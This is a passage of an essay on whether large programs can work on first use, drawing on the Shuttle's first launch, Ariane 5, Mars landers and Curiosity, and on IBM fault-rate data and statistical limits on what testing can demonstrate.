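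Voting protects against broken hardware, but not against a mistake that all four copies of the program share. (The first Ariane 5 rocket later failed because its main and backup computers ran identical software.) In 1976 NASA therefore decided to put a different program in the fifth computer. Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, wrote this backup in California with its own operating system. During ascent and re-entry, the backup monitored the sensor data that the main computers collected and calculated its own commands, which had no effect unless an astronaut pressed a red button. If the main computers swung the engines fully to one side when air pressure was at its peak, the vehicle would break up in about 0.4 seconds. In milder failures, the crew had around ten seconds to press the button.

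The two programs shared NASA's requirements, a programming language, a compiler (the tool that translates code into machine instructions) and a model of computer, so a mistake in any of these could have affected both. NASA went further with its later Orion spacecraft, whose backup also has different hardware and a different compiler, according to *Orion Backup Flight Software (BFS)*.

Adding a backup created new difficulties. The main program ran urgent tasks first and let others run late, while the backup gave every task a fixed slot. IBM had to put the main program's tasks on a regular cycle so that the backup could predict when data would arrive. It made this change late in development and left out a few tasks, including the one that collected radio commands from Mission Control. The backup guarded against bad data by ignoring any data line on which the main computers requested data at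 an unexpected time. Garman wrote that people on the project still argued about whether the backup had made the system more reliable.

### How a longer delay stopped the countdown

Technicians switched on the first main computer about 30 hours before the planned launch. The program then scheduled its repeating tasks in step with the telemetry, the data that the vehicle sends to the ground, by calculating a start time slightly in the future. If that time had already passed, the operating system moved it one 40-millisecond cycle later.

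The calculation needed the current time. Four computers reading a clock separately would get slightly different answers, so they used the scheduled time of the first entry in a shared list of upcoming tasks. Hundreds of tasks ran each second, so this time was always close to the present. If the list was empty, the program read the clock instead. The list should have been empty when the first computer started up, because no tasks were running yet.

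Two changes made this unsafe. In 1978, according to the IBM engineers, programmers began using a shared subroutine to set up the data lines during start-up. Its 50-millisecond delay put an entry in the list. The program now used that entry as the current time, but it was close enough to the real time that the calculation still worked. In 1979 programmers raised the delay to 80 milliseconds because the subroutine could overload the computer during flight. (Garman dates both changes about a year later.) The time the program used was now further ahead of the real time. If the calculated start time fell between the two, the program treated it as past and postponed it by a cycle. This could happen during 15 milliseconds of every second, so the chance at each start-up was about 1 in 67.

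Before the first launch, a chance timing error made nearly every task in the Shuttle's main computers run one cycle late. The task that collected commands from Mission Control ran on time, so it appeared to be one cycle early compared with the others. The error did no harm for 30 hours, and the ground systems did not detect it. When the backup computer started, 20 minutes before launch, it detected requests for data at the wrong times, so it ignored two of the four groups of lines that carried most of the flight sensors' data.

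Restarting the main computers would have solved the problem, but they were helping to manage a fully fuelled vehicle, so NASA called off the launch. By early afternoon its experts had worked out from copies of the computers' memory that the tasks were a cycle late. A restart that night fixed the problem. The experts knew that the error could arise only at start-up, not during the flight, so NASA launched on Sunday without changing the software. About eight hours after *Columbia* lifted off, an IBM analyst worked out why the start time had slipped.

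### Why testing missed the fault

About 50 people spent two years testing the guidance, navigation and control software for the first flight and wrote around 1,000 test cases. IBM ran the flight program on real flight computers connected to a simulation of the whole mission, from countdown to landing. Its engineers told Spector and Gifford that they had never seen the tasks lose synchronization in tens of thousands of hours of testing.

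Most simulations started from a saved point in the mission, because starting the computers from scratch took too long. To expose the fault, a test had to start from scratch, run the main and backup programs together, and use real telemetry hardware, since the simulated version did not reproduce the timing closely enough. Even then, the fault would have appeared in only 1 start out of 67. After the flight, engineers in NASA's avionics laboratory spent eight hours turning computers on and off, and the fault appeared on the 75th start. At that rate, a tester would need about 21 hours to complete the roughly 200 starts that give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault. That is a small fraction of the tens of thousands of hours spent on testing, but nobody had a reason to try it.

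Garman wrote that the fault had apparently occurred in one laboratory about four months before the flight, so someone may have seen it. Testers who see a fault once and can't repeat it are tempted to blame the laboratory equipment or to assume that another software change has already fixed it.

Testing time was also scarce. In *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015), a collection of slides about the software's most dangerous faults, James Orr recalls that one test of the motion sensors took 18 hours of computer time. Orr, who helped check the software, had three hours each weekend, so a single run took six or seven weeks.

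Garman didn't think it useful to blame a programmer. He thought no analysis tool of the time could have connected a delay in a data-line routine with the calculation of a start time, and he asked researchers for reliable ways to modify software. In *STS-1 Failure to Sync* (2006), he again attributed the problem to "change" and called it "otherwise benign".

### The faults that flew

Other faults aboard *Columbia* were not benign. Orr lists four that could have killed the crew and that engineers discovered only after the flight.

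| Found | What would have triggered the fault | Estimated chance | Could the backup have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1981 | The third main engine fails about a second after the second | Below 1 in 240 | Yes |
| March 1986 | An emergency worsens within 1.5 seconds of the start of a fuel transfer | Below 1 in 240 | No |
| July 1986 | The engines stop early, within a narrow range of speeds | About 1 in 10,000 | Yes, if the vehicle was still controllable |
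| April 1988 | An engine fails within 40 milliseconds of booster ignition | About 1 in 100,000 | Only if the crew noticed in time |

The crew of the second flight found the first of these errors by accident while using a simulator to practise an emergency landing in Spain. All four main computers stopped at once, and the backup took over. The program had restarted an interrupted fuel-dumping task without resetting a counter, and the wrong value sent every computer to the wrong part of the program. This was the shared failure that NASA had feared in 1976.

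IBM then asked three recent recruits to work out how to find similar mistakes. They wrote seven questions for programmers to ask about each piece of code, and a search using these questions found 17 more faults. One would have disabled safety checks on the booster rockets during ascent. The search should also have caught the fault that engineers found in March 1986, but somebody had apparently examined it and wrongly dismissed it.

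A fault in 1984 came closer to causing a disaster. A mission that June had about a 1-in-6 chance of sending badly timed commands to the device that detaches the boosters and fuel tank. The crew would then have had only about four seconds to switch to the backup. The countdown stopped six seconds before lift-off, and engineers found the fault the following month. They had expected the device to handle the bad timing, but a test in August showed that it would not. NASA delayed the next launch attempt, which was hours away, by two days to install and check a correction.

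The Shuttle software nevertheless has a reputation for being almost perfect. By the mid-1990s, each of its three latest versions contained 420,000 lines and had one known error. Holzmann, writing about spacecraft software, estimates as a rule of thumb that one defect per thousand lines remains after all reviews and tests, or one per ten thousand with exceptional effort. By that rule, a program of this length would still have about 42 defects even with exceptional effort.

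Orr's figures, which have the benefit of hindsight, show a higher error rate. When the orbiter *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, for reasons unrelated to software, the flight program contained more than 300 faults that people found over the next 25 years. In a program of 420,000 lines, that is about 0.7 per thousand, close to Holzmann's ordinary rate. The two figures do not strictly conflict, since programmers had a decade to make repairs between them. But the low figure counts only known errors, so it is probably too low.

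NASA expected to spend about $20 million on the Shuttle's software but spent about $200 million, partly because the agency and its contractors made over 2,000 changes to the requirements between 1975 and the first flight. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) reports that about 275 people supported the software, and that NASA normally checked each new version for six to nine months before it flew. Whenever someone found a fault, the team removed it, looked for its root cause, corrected the weakness in their procedures that had let it through, and searched for similar faults.

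The backup had never taken control in flight by the time of that report. Orr counts 17 faults of the most severe class in software released from 1981 onwards. People found all 17 through ground tests or by reading the code. According to the encyclopedia article *Space Shuttle program*, 133 of the 135 missions succeeded, and software caused neither of the two losses.

### Whether the first flight counts as working the first time

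The flight supports the claim that large programs always contain faults at first use. If first use includes the countdown, the flight also supports the claim that they always fail in some way. The countdown should be included because the software was already managing a fuelled vehicle with two people inside.

The claim about catastrophic failure does not hold for this launch. One safe flight could be luck, so NASA's later estimate of the risks is more informative than the outcome. Orr reports that NASA put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew on the first flight at 1 in 12. The chance that a software error would cause a disaster during ascent and the ejection seats would fail to save the crew was about 1 in 600. Software therefore accounted for roughly 2 per cent of the risk, even though the program contained hundreds of faults. The estimate depends on modelling, but it is consistent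 with the four faults in the table, which all needed rare combinations of events.

The claim about realistic testing is harder to judge. The orbiter had made about ten approach and landing flights in the 1970s, some attached to a Boeing 747 and others gliding after release at 20,000 feet. On the first free flight, a cracked solder joint disabled one of the computers. The other computers isolated it within about 0.4 seconds, and the crew landed safely. IBM later turned the incident into a standard test. These flights gave the operating system a realistic trial, but they used only a small part of the re-entry software. No Shuttle had flown to orbit or returned from it before the 1981 launch, which carried a crew.

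The engineers had to rely mainly on simulation for launch, orbit and most of re-entry. The Apollo programmers had faced a similar problem. Margaret Hamilton, who directed the programming of Apollo's onboard software, wrote in a memo quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Practicing Safe Software* that it "had to work the first time it was 'tested' in its real environment". *Columbia*'s flight is therefore a partial counterexample to the claim that a large program needs a realistic trial before it can work.

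Simulation was more useful for the Shuttle than it could have been for missile defence, because engineers could model gravity, air and engines fairly well, and no enemy was trying to make the models wrong. The models still had gaps. Analysis after the flight showed that the ascent settings NASA had supplied would not have given *Columbia* an adequate ability to return to the launch site in an emergency. The software had used the settings correctly, so even a program without faults would have had the same problem.

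Years of testing, including simulated flights and code inspections, probably contributed most to the success. Engineers logged 2,764 errors in the main program before the first flight, and Orr estimates that about 55 of them could have killed a crew. Four faults that serious are known to have remained in the software when *Columbia* flew.

Postponing the launch gave NASA two days to deal with a problem that testing had missed, and a postponement in 1984 also gave it time to deal with one. But postponement helps only with faults found before lift-off. For later failures, the astronauts had the backup program, ejection seats and help from Mission Control. They also had a spare computer, already loaded with the re-entry program, which they could install by hand if all the others failed.

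## Rockets and Mars landers that had one attempt

*Columbia*'s crew had several ways to survive a software failure, but an uncrewed rocket or a Mars lander usually has fewer. A rocket can be destroyed less than a minute after lift-off, and a Mars lander is so far away that its controllers don't learn the outcome until minutes after the landing is over. Engineers can seldom rehearse such a flight from beginning to end, so the software for these missions comes closer than most to having a single attempt.

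### Ariane 5's first flight

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket took off from French Guiana carrying four scientific satellites. About 37 seconds after its main engine ignited, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a calculation that served no purpose after liftoff.

The rocket measured its orientation and movement with an inertial reference system, a unit containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer. One routine in this computer aligned the instruments before launch. It calculated a value related to horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767. During the flight the value exceeded that limit and the conversion caused an error. The computer then shut down, as its specification required after any error.

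Europe's previous rocket, Ariane 4, used practically the same program without trouble, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times faster. If the value rose in proportion to speed and reached 10,000 at some point in an Ariane 4 flight, it would reach 50,000 at the same point in an Ariane 5 flight, well over the limit.

The routine ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of a requirement from Ariane 4. Engineers wanted to be able to restart a countdown that stopped in its last few seconds without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but its developers kept the software the same for both rockets, presumably because they saw no reason to change a program that worked.

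The programmers knew that conversions of this kind could fail, and they protected four of the seven variables they had identified as risks. They left the other three unprotected to help keep the computer's workload below a target of 80 per cent. They believed that these values would stay small enough, either for physical reasons or because the margin was wide. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

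An identical backup unit had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The shutdown rule was meant for broken hardware, but here it shut down two units whose hardware was working. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the force of the air tore the rocket apart. Restarting the units in flight was not feasible because they could not easily recalculate the rocket's orientation. The inquiry concluded that the units should have kept sending their best estimates.

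Engineers could have found the fault on the ground by putting the inertial unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals for an Ariane 5 flight. Nobody ran this test, mainly because the specification did not include the trajectory. Engineers did simulate many complete flights, but with a software model in place of the real units. The project had planned to include the real units but dropped that plan in 1992, partly because they had supposedly passed their own tests and partly because the simulated signals would not have been precise enough. After the explosion, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

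This program had flown for years on Ariane 4, but on a gentler trajectory, so those flights did not realistically test it for Ariane 5. The case therefore supports the claim that large programs need realistic testing before they can work on first use. It is weaker evidence that such failures are unavoidable, because a feasible test would have exposed this one.

The four satellites had only one attempt, but Ariane 5 flew another 116 times before it retired in 2023. Replacements for the satellites reached orbit in 2000.

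### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It turned its antenna away from Earth to prepare for its descent, as planned, and nobody heard from it again. To save money, the project had not equipped it to transmit during the descent, so investigators had to infer what happened from designs, code and tests of similar hardware. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, concluded in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the software probably shut down the engines too early.

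The lander was meant to unfold its three legs at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, while hanging from a parachute. A magnetic sensor in each leg would signal contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. It was supposed to ignore any such signal until the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres.

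Unfolding a leg shook it enough to set off the sensor. In most tests the false signal lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. The program recorded a touchdown if it got two positive readings, which a signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produced and one of 10 to 20 sometimes did. At 40 metres the program checked for broken sensors by looking for any that still gave a positive reading. The shaking had stopped about a minute earlier, so the sensor passed the check, but the touchdown was still in memory and the program turned off the engines. According to John Casani, who led the investigation, the lander would probably have been falling at 13 metres per second when the engines stopped and would have hit the ground at 22, instead of the planned 2.4 (*Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, 2000).

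An extra line of code that reset the stored value before each check would have prevented this. Engineers added that line to the lander they were preparing for 2001.

The requirements for the spacecraft as a whole included the instruction to ignore early signals, but the software requirements did not, so the programmers had no reason to write a test for it. The early sensor readings that contributed to the problem were themselves a precaution against sudden changes in the processor's workload, which had caused trouble on previous missions.

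JPL describes several occasions on which people might have found the fault:

- On 16 June 1997, a test of the legs produced the false signal. Programmers reviewed the touchdown code two weeks later, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend.
- In June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs while the flight software was running. A wiring mistake stopped the sensor signals from getting through. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to check it, but did not unfold the legs again.
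- In the autumn of 1999, after another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, was lost, more than 50 senior experts looked for ways in which the landing could fail. They listed a false touchdown signal among the possibilities, but the contractor's description of the software satisfied them that it would not happen.

Engineers found the fault after the loss, during a test of the 2001 lander. One of them pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, released it and was surprised when the engines later shut down.

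The explanation is still an inference. Investigators twice unfolded the legs of the 2001 lander in a cold vacuum chamber, and both times at least one false signal would have stopped the engines. JPL had little doubt about the probable cause, but it listed six other plausible ways the mission could have failed, including a landing on rough ground and a loss of control during the descent, and no flight data could rule them out.

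Money was short throughout the project. NASA had asked for a lander at about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, itself a cheap mission. Much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and many technical areas had only one specialist. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* reported an estimate that the failed missions were underfunded by about 30 per cent.

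These conditions make the mission a poor guide to what a well-funded team can do. But the experts' review is more worrying than the missed test on Ariane 5, because specialists thought of the right failure, asked about it before the landing and accepted a wrong answer. The decisive test is easy to name afterwards, but at the time it was one of a great many that an overworked team might have run.

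### Buran's single flight

The Soviet shuttle Buran flew into space once, on 15 November 1988, without a crew. It circled the Earth twice and landed itself on a runway at the Baikonur launch site about three and a half hours after lift-off. The ground computers had stopped the first launch attempt on 29 October, 51 seconds before lift-off, because a platform attached to the rocket did not move away in time. As with *Columbia*, the delay gave the engineers time to fix a known problem.

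As it came in to land in a strong wind, Buran made a turn that surprised some of the people watching from the ground. Its program had selected a longer approach to lose excess speed, and Buran still touched down within a few metres of the runway's centre line. The turn was one of the manoeuvres built into the program, which shows that software can handle varying conditions on its first use if its designers have allowed for them.

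Buran's designers had also rehearsed the landing thoroughly. A full-size copy with jet engines made about two dozen flights from 1985 to 1988, many of which ended in automatic landings. Small models had tested the heat shield and the vehicle's shape at high speed. The designers could not rehearse the complete flight, but they had tested the last few minutes realistically, so Buran, like *Columbia*, is a partial counterexample.

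The Soviet Union collapsed before Buran could fly again, and one successful flight is weak evidence of its reliability. If each flight had carried a one-in-three risk of disaster, the first would still have had a two-in-three chance of going well.

### Curiosity's landing

The rover Curiosity landed on Mars in August 2012 using a method that nobody had tried in full. A parachute slowed the spacecraft from about 1,500 to 300 kilometres per hour. Then a rocket-powered platform carried the rover down, lowered it to the ground on cables, let go and flew off to crash at a safe distance. Controllers on Earth received news of the landing 14 minutes later.

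Gerard Holzmann, who led JPL's work on reliable software, writes in *Mars Code* that Curiosity used more code than all earlier missions to Mars combined, from every country. Communications of the ACM puts it at a few million lines. By Holzmann's rule of thumb for remaining defects, mentioned in connection with the Shuttle, a program of that size would still have several hundred defects even with exceptional effort.

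JPL's programmers based their coding rules on mistakes that had damaged earlier missions. There were no more than 31 rules for mission-critical code, and a computer could check most of them. One rule required every loop to have a fixed maximum number of repetitions, so that the program could not get stuck in it. Another required frequent assertions, which are statements in the code that check that a condition holds when it should. Earlier missions had disabled their assertions after testing, but Curiosity kept them on in flight. A failed assertion would normally put the spacecraft into a safe state and let engineers investigate.

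Every night, four programs searched the latest code for likely mistakes. Between 2008 and 2012 the team held 145 code reviews, which dealt with about 10,000 comments from colleagues and 30,000 reports from the programs. More than 33,000 of these, about 84 per cent, led to changes. Some concerned broken coding rules rather than faults that would have caused a failure, so the total is not a count of bugs.

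Timing errors were a particular concern because the software ran 120 tasks in parallel, and ordinary tests try only a few of the orders in which such tasks can run. JPL made models of several critical parts of the code and used a program called Spin to search every possible order in each model for one that broke a stated rule. One of these parts was the procedure that decides which of the two main computers takes control. JPL found weaknesses this way, and programmers removed them before launch. The method works only for rules that somebody has thought to state and for parts small enough to search.

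The team also avoided Ariane 5's mistake of running the same software on the backup. Curiosity's second computer had a simpler version of the landing program and could take over if the main computer failed.

Engineers could not rehearse the whole landing on Earth, where gravity is stronger and the air is much thicker. They tested the parachute in a wind tunnel, flew the radar on a helicopter and a jet, and simulated the complete descent many times. They also allowed for error by setting a target area about 20 kilometres long and 7 wide. The rover landed roughly 2.4 kilometres from the centre of that area.

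Other problems appeared after launch. Three days into the flight, the computer restarted unexpectedly while processing navigation data. Engineers took about two months to trace the cause to a previously unknown quirk in the processor's memory management, and they changed its settings well before the landing. In March 2013, when the rover was on Mars, a software fault attached an unrelated file to a command file. A protective check detected the wrong file size and put the rover on standby until engineers had dealt with the problem.

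Curiosity is a strong counterexample to the claim that large programs always fail catastrophically in first use, because its landing software worked the first time it was used for a real landing. The mission is still consistent with the claim about faults, and the restart during the flight was a failure in the ordinary sense. Engineers had eight months to repair any problems they found before the landing, when repairs were impossible for a few minutes.

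### When the means of repair can fail

Mars Pathfinder, which landed on 4 July 1997, is the best-known example of a repair from Earth. A few days after the landing, its computer began to restart itself. A low-priority task that handled weather data was using a shared resource that an urgent task needed. The urgent task had to wait for the weather task to finish using the resource, but medium-priority tasks kept interrupting the weather task. A safety check found that the urgent task was late and restarted the computer. JPL's engineers reproduced the problem on a copy of the spacecraft's computer and sent a correction that gave the weather task the urgent task's priority while the urgent task was waiting for it.

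The engineers had seen unexplained restarts before launch but couldn't reproduce them, much as with the Shuttle's timing fault. The repair worked because Pathfinder was safely on the ground with its radio working, and each restart lost only some of that day's observations. An unexpected restart in the last minutes of the descent would have been far more dangerous.

Viking 1, which had landed in 1976, was lost because of an attempted repair. By 1982 its battery was wearing out, and engineers sent new software to change how it discharged. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive commands, including any to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses this episode, along with the loss of the spacecraft Mars Observer, as a warning about superintelligence.

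Viking's engineers had planned for repairs, and their plan had kept the lander useful for years beyond its intended life. But the lander received updates through an antenna that an update could disable. A separate receiver that no update could affect, or a timer that restored the old software if no command arrived, would have protected the lander against this mistake.

Mars Polar Lander also had a faulty timer. The software was supposed to switch to a backup receiver if no command arrived for 24 hours. After landing, however, it would start this countdown only once it had received a command, so the countdown would never have started if the main receiver had failed during the descent. A second mistake would also have prevented the switch, because the timer went back to 24 hours whenever the lander woke from sleep, and the lander was never awake for that long. Tests had missed the problem because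 engineers always began by sending commands after a successful landing. In some cases, a separate sequence would still have switched receivers after a few days.

A safety mechanism can also do harm while working as designed. In ENGenious' *Ruling Out Bad Behavior*, Holzmann describes a spacecraft whose protective software repeated the same response until the batteries were empty and controllers could no longer command it. Partly for this reason, engineers sometimes turn such software off. NASA said before Mars Polar Lander's arrival that spacecraft usually disable this protection during landings and other critical events. A standby mode is useful in space or on the ground, but a lander that stops to wait for instructions during its descent will crash.

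The chance of recovery therefore depends on when a fault causes a failure and on which equipment still works. Pathfinder's fault did not affect the radio, while Viking's faulty update disabled the equipment needed to correct the error. Classifying both only as missions that allowed software updates would hide this difference.

### How often Mars landings succeed

By October 2026, sixteen landers had entered the Martian atmosphere to attempt a controlled landing, and ten had worked on the surface as planned, a success rate of about 63 per cent. The ten were NASA's Viking 1 and 2, Pathfinder, Spirit, Opportunity, Phoenix, Curiosity, InSight and Perseverance, and China's Zhurong. The count leaves out missions that never reached the atmosphere and two small experimental probes that travelled with Mars Polar Lander and were designed to hit the ground at high speed. Both probes were lost, and including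 them would lower the rate to 56 per cent.

| Failed lander | What happened | Was software to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Mars 2, 1971 | Entered the atmosphere too steeply and crashed | Possibly |
| Mars 3, 1971 | Landed, then stopped transmitting within seconds | Unknown |
| Mars 6, 1974 | Fell silent shortly before landing | Unknown |
| Mars Polar Lander, 1999 | Probably shut its engines down too early | Probably |
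| Beagle 2, 2003 | Landed, but did not open all its solar panels | No sign of it |
| Schiaparelli, 2016 | Released its parachute too early and crashed | Partly |

Schiaparelli, a European test lander, swung more violently under its parachute than its designers had expected. For about a second, the motion exceeded what one sensor could measure. The software kept using the sensor's maximum reading and eventually calculated that the lander was below ground level. It released the parachute and fired the engines for only about three seconds, while the lander was still almost four kilometres up. As on Ariane 5, a value exceeded the range the designers had allowed for.

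Software was a probable or partial cause of failure in two of the sixteen attempts, or about 13 per cent, and in three if Mars 2 is counted. The share might be larger, because nobody knows what happened to two of the Soviet landers.

If a first attempt is especially dangerous, new designs should fail more often than repeated ones. Grouping the landers into design families gives this some support. Of the eight landers that were the first of their design, four worked (Viking 1, Pathfinder, Curiosity and Zhurong) and four failed (Mars 2, Mars Polar Lander, Beagle 2 and Schiaparelli). Six of the eight later landers of a similar design worked. Phoenix counts as a later lander because engineers built it from the 2001 lander, whose touchdown code they had already corrected. The numbers are too small to establish much, and moving one or two landers to a different family would change them.

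The overall success rate is not a reliable forecast either. Even if the sixteen landing attempts had been independent trials with the same chance of success, that chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 82 per cent. The rate also depends heavily on who built the lander, since NASA succeeded in nine of ten attempts and everyone else in one of six. The early landers had tiny programs by modern standards, so their results are weak evidence about large software.

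The individual missions in this section are even less suitable for estimating a rate, because people remember them for failing or succeeding spectacularly. Comparisons between the failures and successes are also uneven, because after a failure a board spends months searching for skipped tests, missing requirements and tired staff. Successful missions probably have many of the same problems, but nobody looks as hard for them. If Pathfinder's landing had failed, an inquiry report might have described its unexplained restarts as an ignored warning.

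Buran and Curiosity shared some advantages. Their engineers understood the relevant physics well and could specify the speed, height and orientation the vehicle needed at each stage. They could test most parts separately under fairly realistic conditions, and they left wide margins for what they could not predict. These advantages do not guarantee success, since the failed missions had most of them too, but the failures happened where one was missing. Ariane 5's specification left out its trajectory, Mars Polar Lander's software requirements left out a sentence, and Schiaparelli's designers underestimated how much it would swing.

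## How often faults cause failures: IBM's records and the limits of testing

*Columbia* flew safely with hundreds of faults in its software, and Curiosity probably landed with hundreds too. To predict whether such a program will run without failing on its first use, engineers need to know how often each fault causes a failure, not just how many faults there are. IBM once had unusually good records of this. Other researchers have since worked out how much confidence such records, or any amount of testing, can justify.

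### Faults that show once in 5,000 years

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM (not the Adams who wrote the thesis on missile defence) published a study of faults found in large programs after release. He wanted to know whether customers should install every available correction in advance or wait until a fault caused them trouble. Installing a correction takes work, and the correction can contain a mistake of its own, so installing it in advance is worthwhile only if the fault would otherwise have caused enough problems.

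Adams treated failures as random events in running time, assumed that each fault had its own average rate, and estimated how widely those rates varied. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that he found about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A thousand customers' machines in constant use accumulate that much running time in five years.

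Data of this kind are rare. Jones (2020) points out in a mailing-list post, *What do we know about software reliability?*, that most collections of fault reports do not include the number of users or any other measure of use. Adams had this information because IBM charged customers by machine use.

Adams found that most of the benefit of installing corrections early came from a relatively small number of faults that caused failures often, which users discovered soon after release. Suppose, for example, that a program has 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years, and one fault that causes a failure every month. Over 50 years, the hundred rare faults together cause one failure, while the frequent one causes 600. Adams concluded that once a program had been in use for some hundreds of months in total, the typical customer would do better to leave most newly found faults alone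 until they caused a problem.

This is good evidence against treating every fault as a likely disaster, but rare faults can add up in a very large program, as *Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* emphasises. If a program had 25,000 faults, the top of McConnell's range for a million delivered lines, and a third of them each caused a failure once in 5,000 years, it would still fail about 1.7 times a year. A rare failure can also be terrible. One of the faults aboard *Columbia* had an estimated 1 in 100,000 or so chance of being triggered, and it could have killed the crew.

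How often a fault causes a failure also depends on how people use the program. A fault that shows up once in 5,000 years in one office may show up every week in another. In *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, Chillarege and Bassin (1995) followed a large IBM operating system for two years after release and found that the mix of conditions that triggered its faults changed over time.

### A limit on what the remaining faults can do

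Adams needed years of customer records to estimate his rates. Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, of the British firm Adelard, found a way to calculate an upper limit on a program's future failure rate without knowing the rate of any individual fault. Their paper, *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, starts with a single fault that causes failures at an average rate of *r* per hour. Programmers remove it as soon as it causes a failure.

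The chance that the fault stays hidden for *t* hours is e^(−*rt*), where e is about 2.718. If it is still there, it causes failures at rate *r*, so its average contribution to the program's failure rate after *t* hours is *r* × e^(−*rt*).

A frequent fault adds little to this later failure rate because someone has almost certainly found and removed it, and a very rare fault, though probably still there, adds little because it seldom causes a failure. Faults between these extremes add the most. The derivative with respect to *r* is (1 − *rt*) × e^(−*rt*), which is zero when *r* = 1/*t*. Substituting this value gives a maximum of 1/(e·*t*). The table shows the effect after 10,000 hours of use.

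| Average time for the fault to cause a failure | Chance that it remains after 10,000 hours | Average contribution from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.005% | one failure in 22 million hours |
| 10,000 hours | 37% | one failure in 27,000 hours |
| 100,000 hours | 90% | one failure in 111,000 hours |
| 1,000,000 hours | 99% | one failure in 1.01 million hours |

Since no fault can add more than 1/(e·*t*) to the failure rate on average, *N* faults add at most *N*/(e·*t*). A program that began with 100 faults and has run for 10,000 hours should therefore fail at most 100/(2.718 × 10,000) = 0.00368 times per hour, or about once in 272 hours.

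The program would fail that often only if all 100 faults had the worst possible rate. If their rates were spread evenly across five orders of magnitude, the failure rate would be about 4.2 times lower, or roughly one failure every 1,140 hours. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, a later paper by Bishop and Bloomfield, derives a less pessimistic limit from evidence that fault rates follow a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

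The basic result rests on three assumptions:

- Removing one fault does not change the rates of the others.
- Programmers notice and correct a fault the first time it causes a failure.
- Future use resembles past use, so each fault's rate stays the same.

Some departures from these assumptions weaken the result only to a limited extent. If a repair introduces a new fault, the same limit applies to that fault, counting from the repair. If programmers need to see five failures before they can diagnose each fault, the limit becomes five times as high, or one failure in about 54 hours. Bishop and Bloomfield also consider a program with several modes of use. Failures may become more frequent whenever users switch to a new mode, but the original limit applies again once every mode has had its share of use.

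If the program has never met a condition, *N*/(e·*t*) sets no limit on failures there, because *t* is zero. The alignment routine that destroyed the first Ariane 5 had flown for years on Ariane 4, but never on a trajectory as fast as Ariane 5's.

The theory fits the available data fairly well. In a laboratory experiment with 31 known faults, most of the times between failures were longer than the predicted minimum, and the one that fell far short came from a bad repair. The Tropico-R telephone exchange sometimes ran more than ten times as long between failures as the predicted minimum. Its reliability dropped again after long use, apparently because newly installed exchanges were configured or used differently, which activated new faults. Bishop and Bloomfield acknowledge that much of their data came from mass-produced industrial systems, where the theory's assumptions are most likely to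 hold.

The result helps explain how ordinary software becomes dependable while it still has many faults. A program with 500 faults, the Microsoft figure for a million released lines, needs about 1.6 million hours of use to guarantee no more than one failure per year of running. A thousand early users who run it continuously and report every failure can accumulate those hours in 67 days.

But the calculation also assumes that the program can be repaired and run again after each failure. The 10,000 hours in the earlier example may include up to 100 such failures. If the first failure is catastrophic, the program has no chance to become more reliable. For a dangerous system, the theory is reassuring only if the faults cause harmless failures first.

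### What a clean test record can show

When software must not fail even once in real use, the evidence that it works has to come from testing beforehand. Even the best possible result, a long series of trials without a failure, supports only a fairly modest claim about its reliability.

Suppose a program fails each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. Its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. A tester can rule out a value of *p* at 95 per cent confidence if a program with that failure probability would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. The chance equals 5 per cent when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the program fails less than once in 1,000 trials. The same rule works if *n* counts hours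 of running instead of trials.

Civil aviation sets a much higher standard. A widely quoted requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that this is not absurd, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure. But demonstrating this reliability by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with a thousand copies running side by side.

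NASA's Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using a standard ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that one copy of a system that just met this standard would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and these systems cost so much that engineers could rarely test more than ten.

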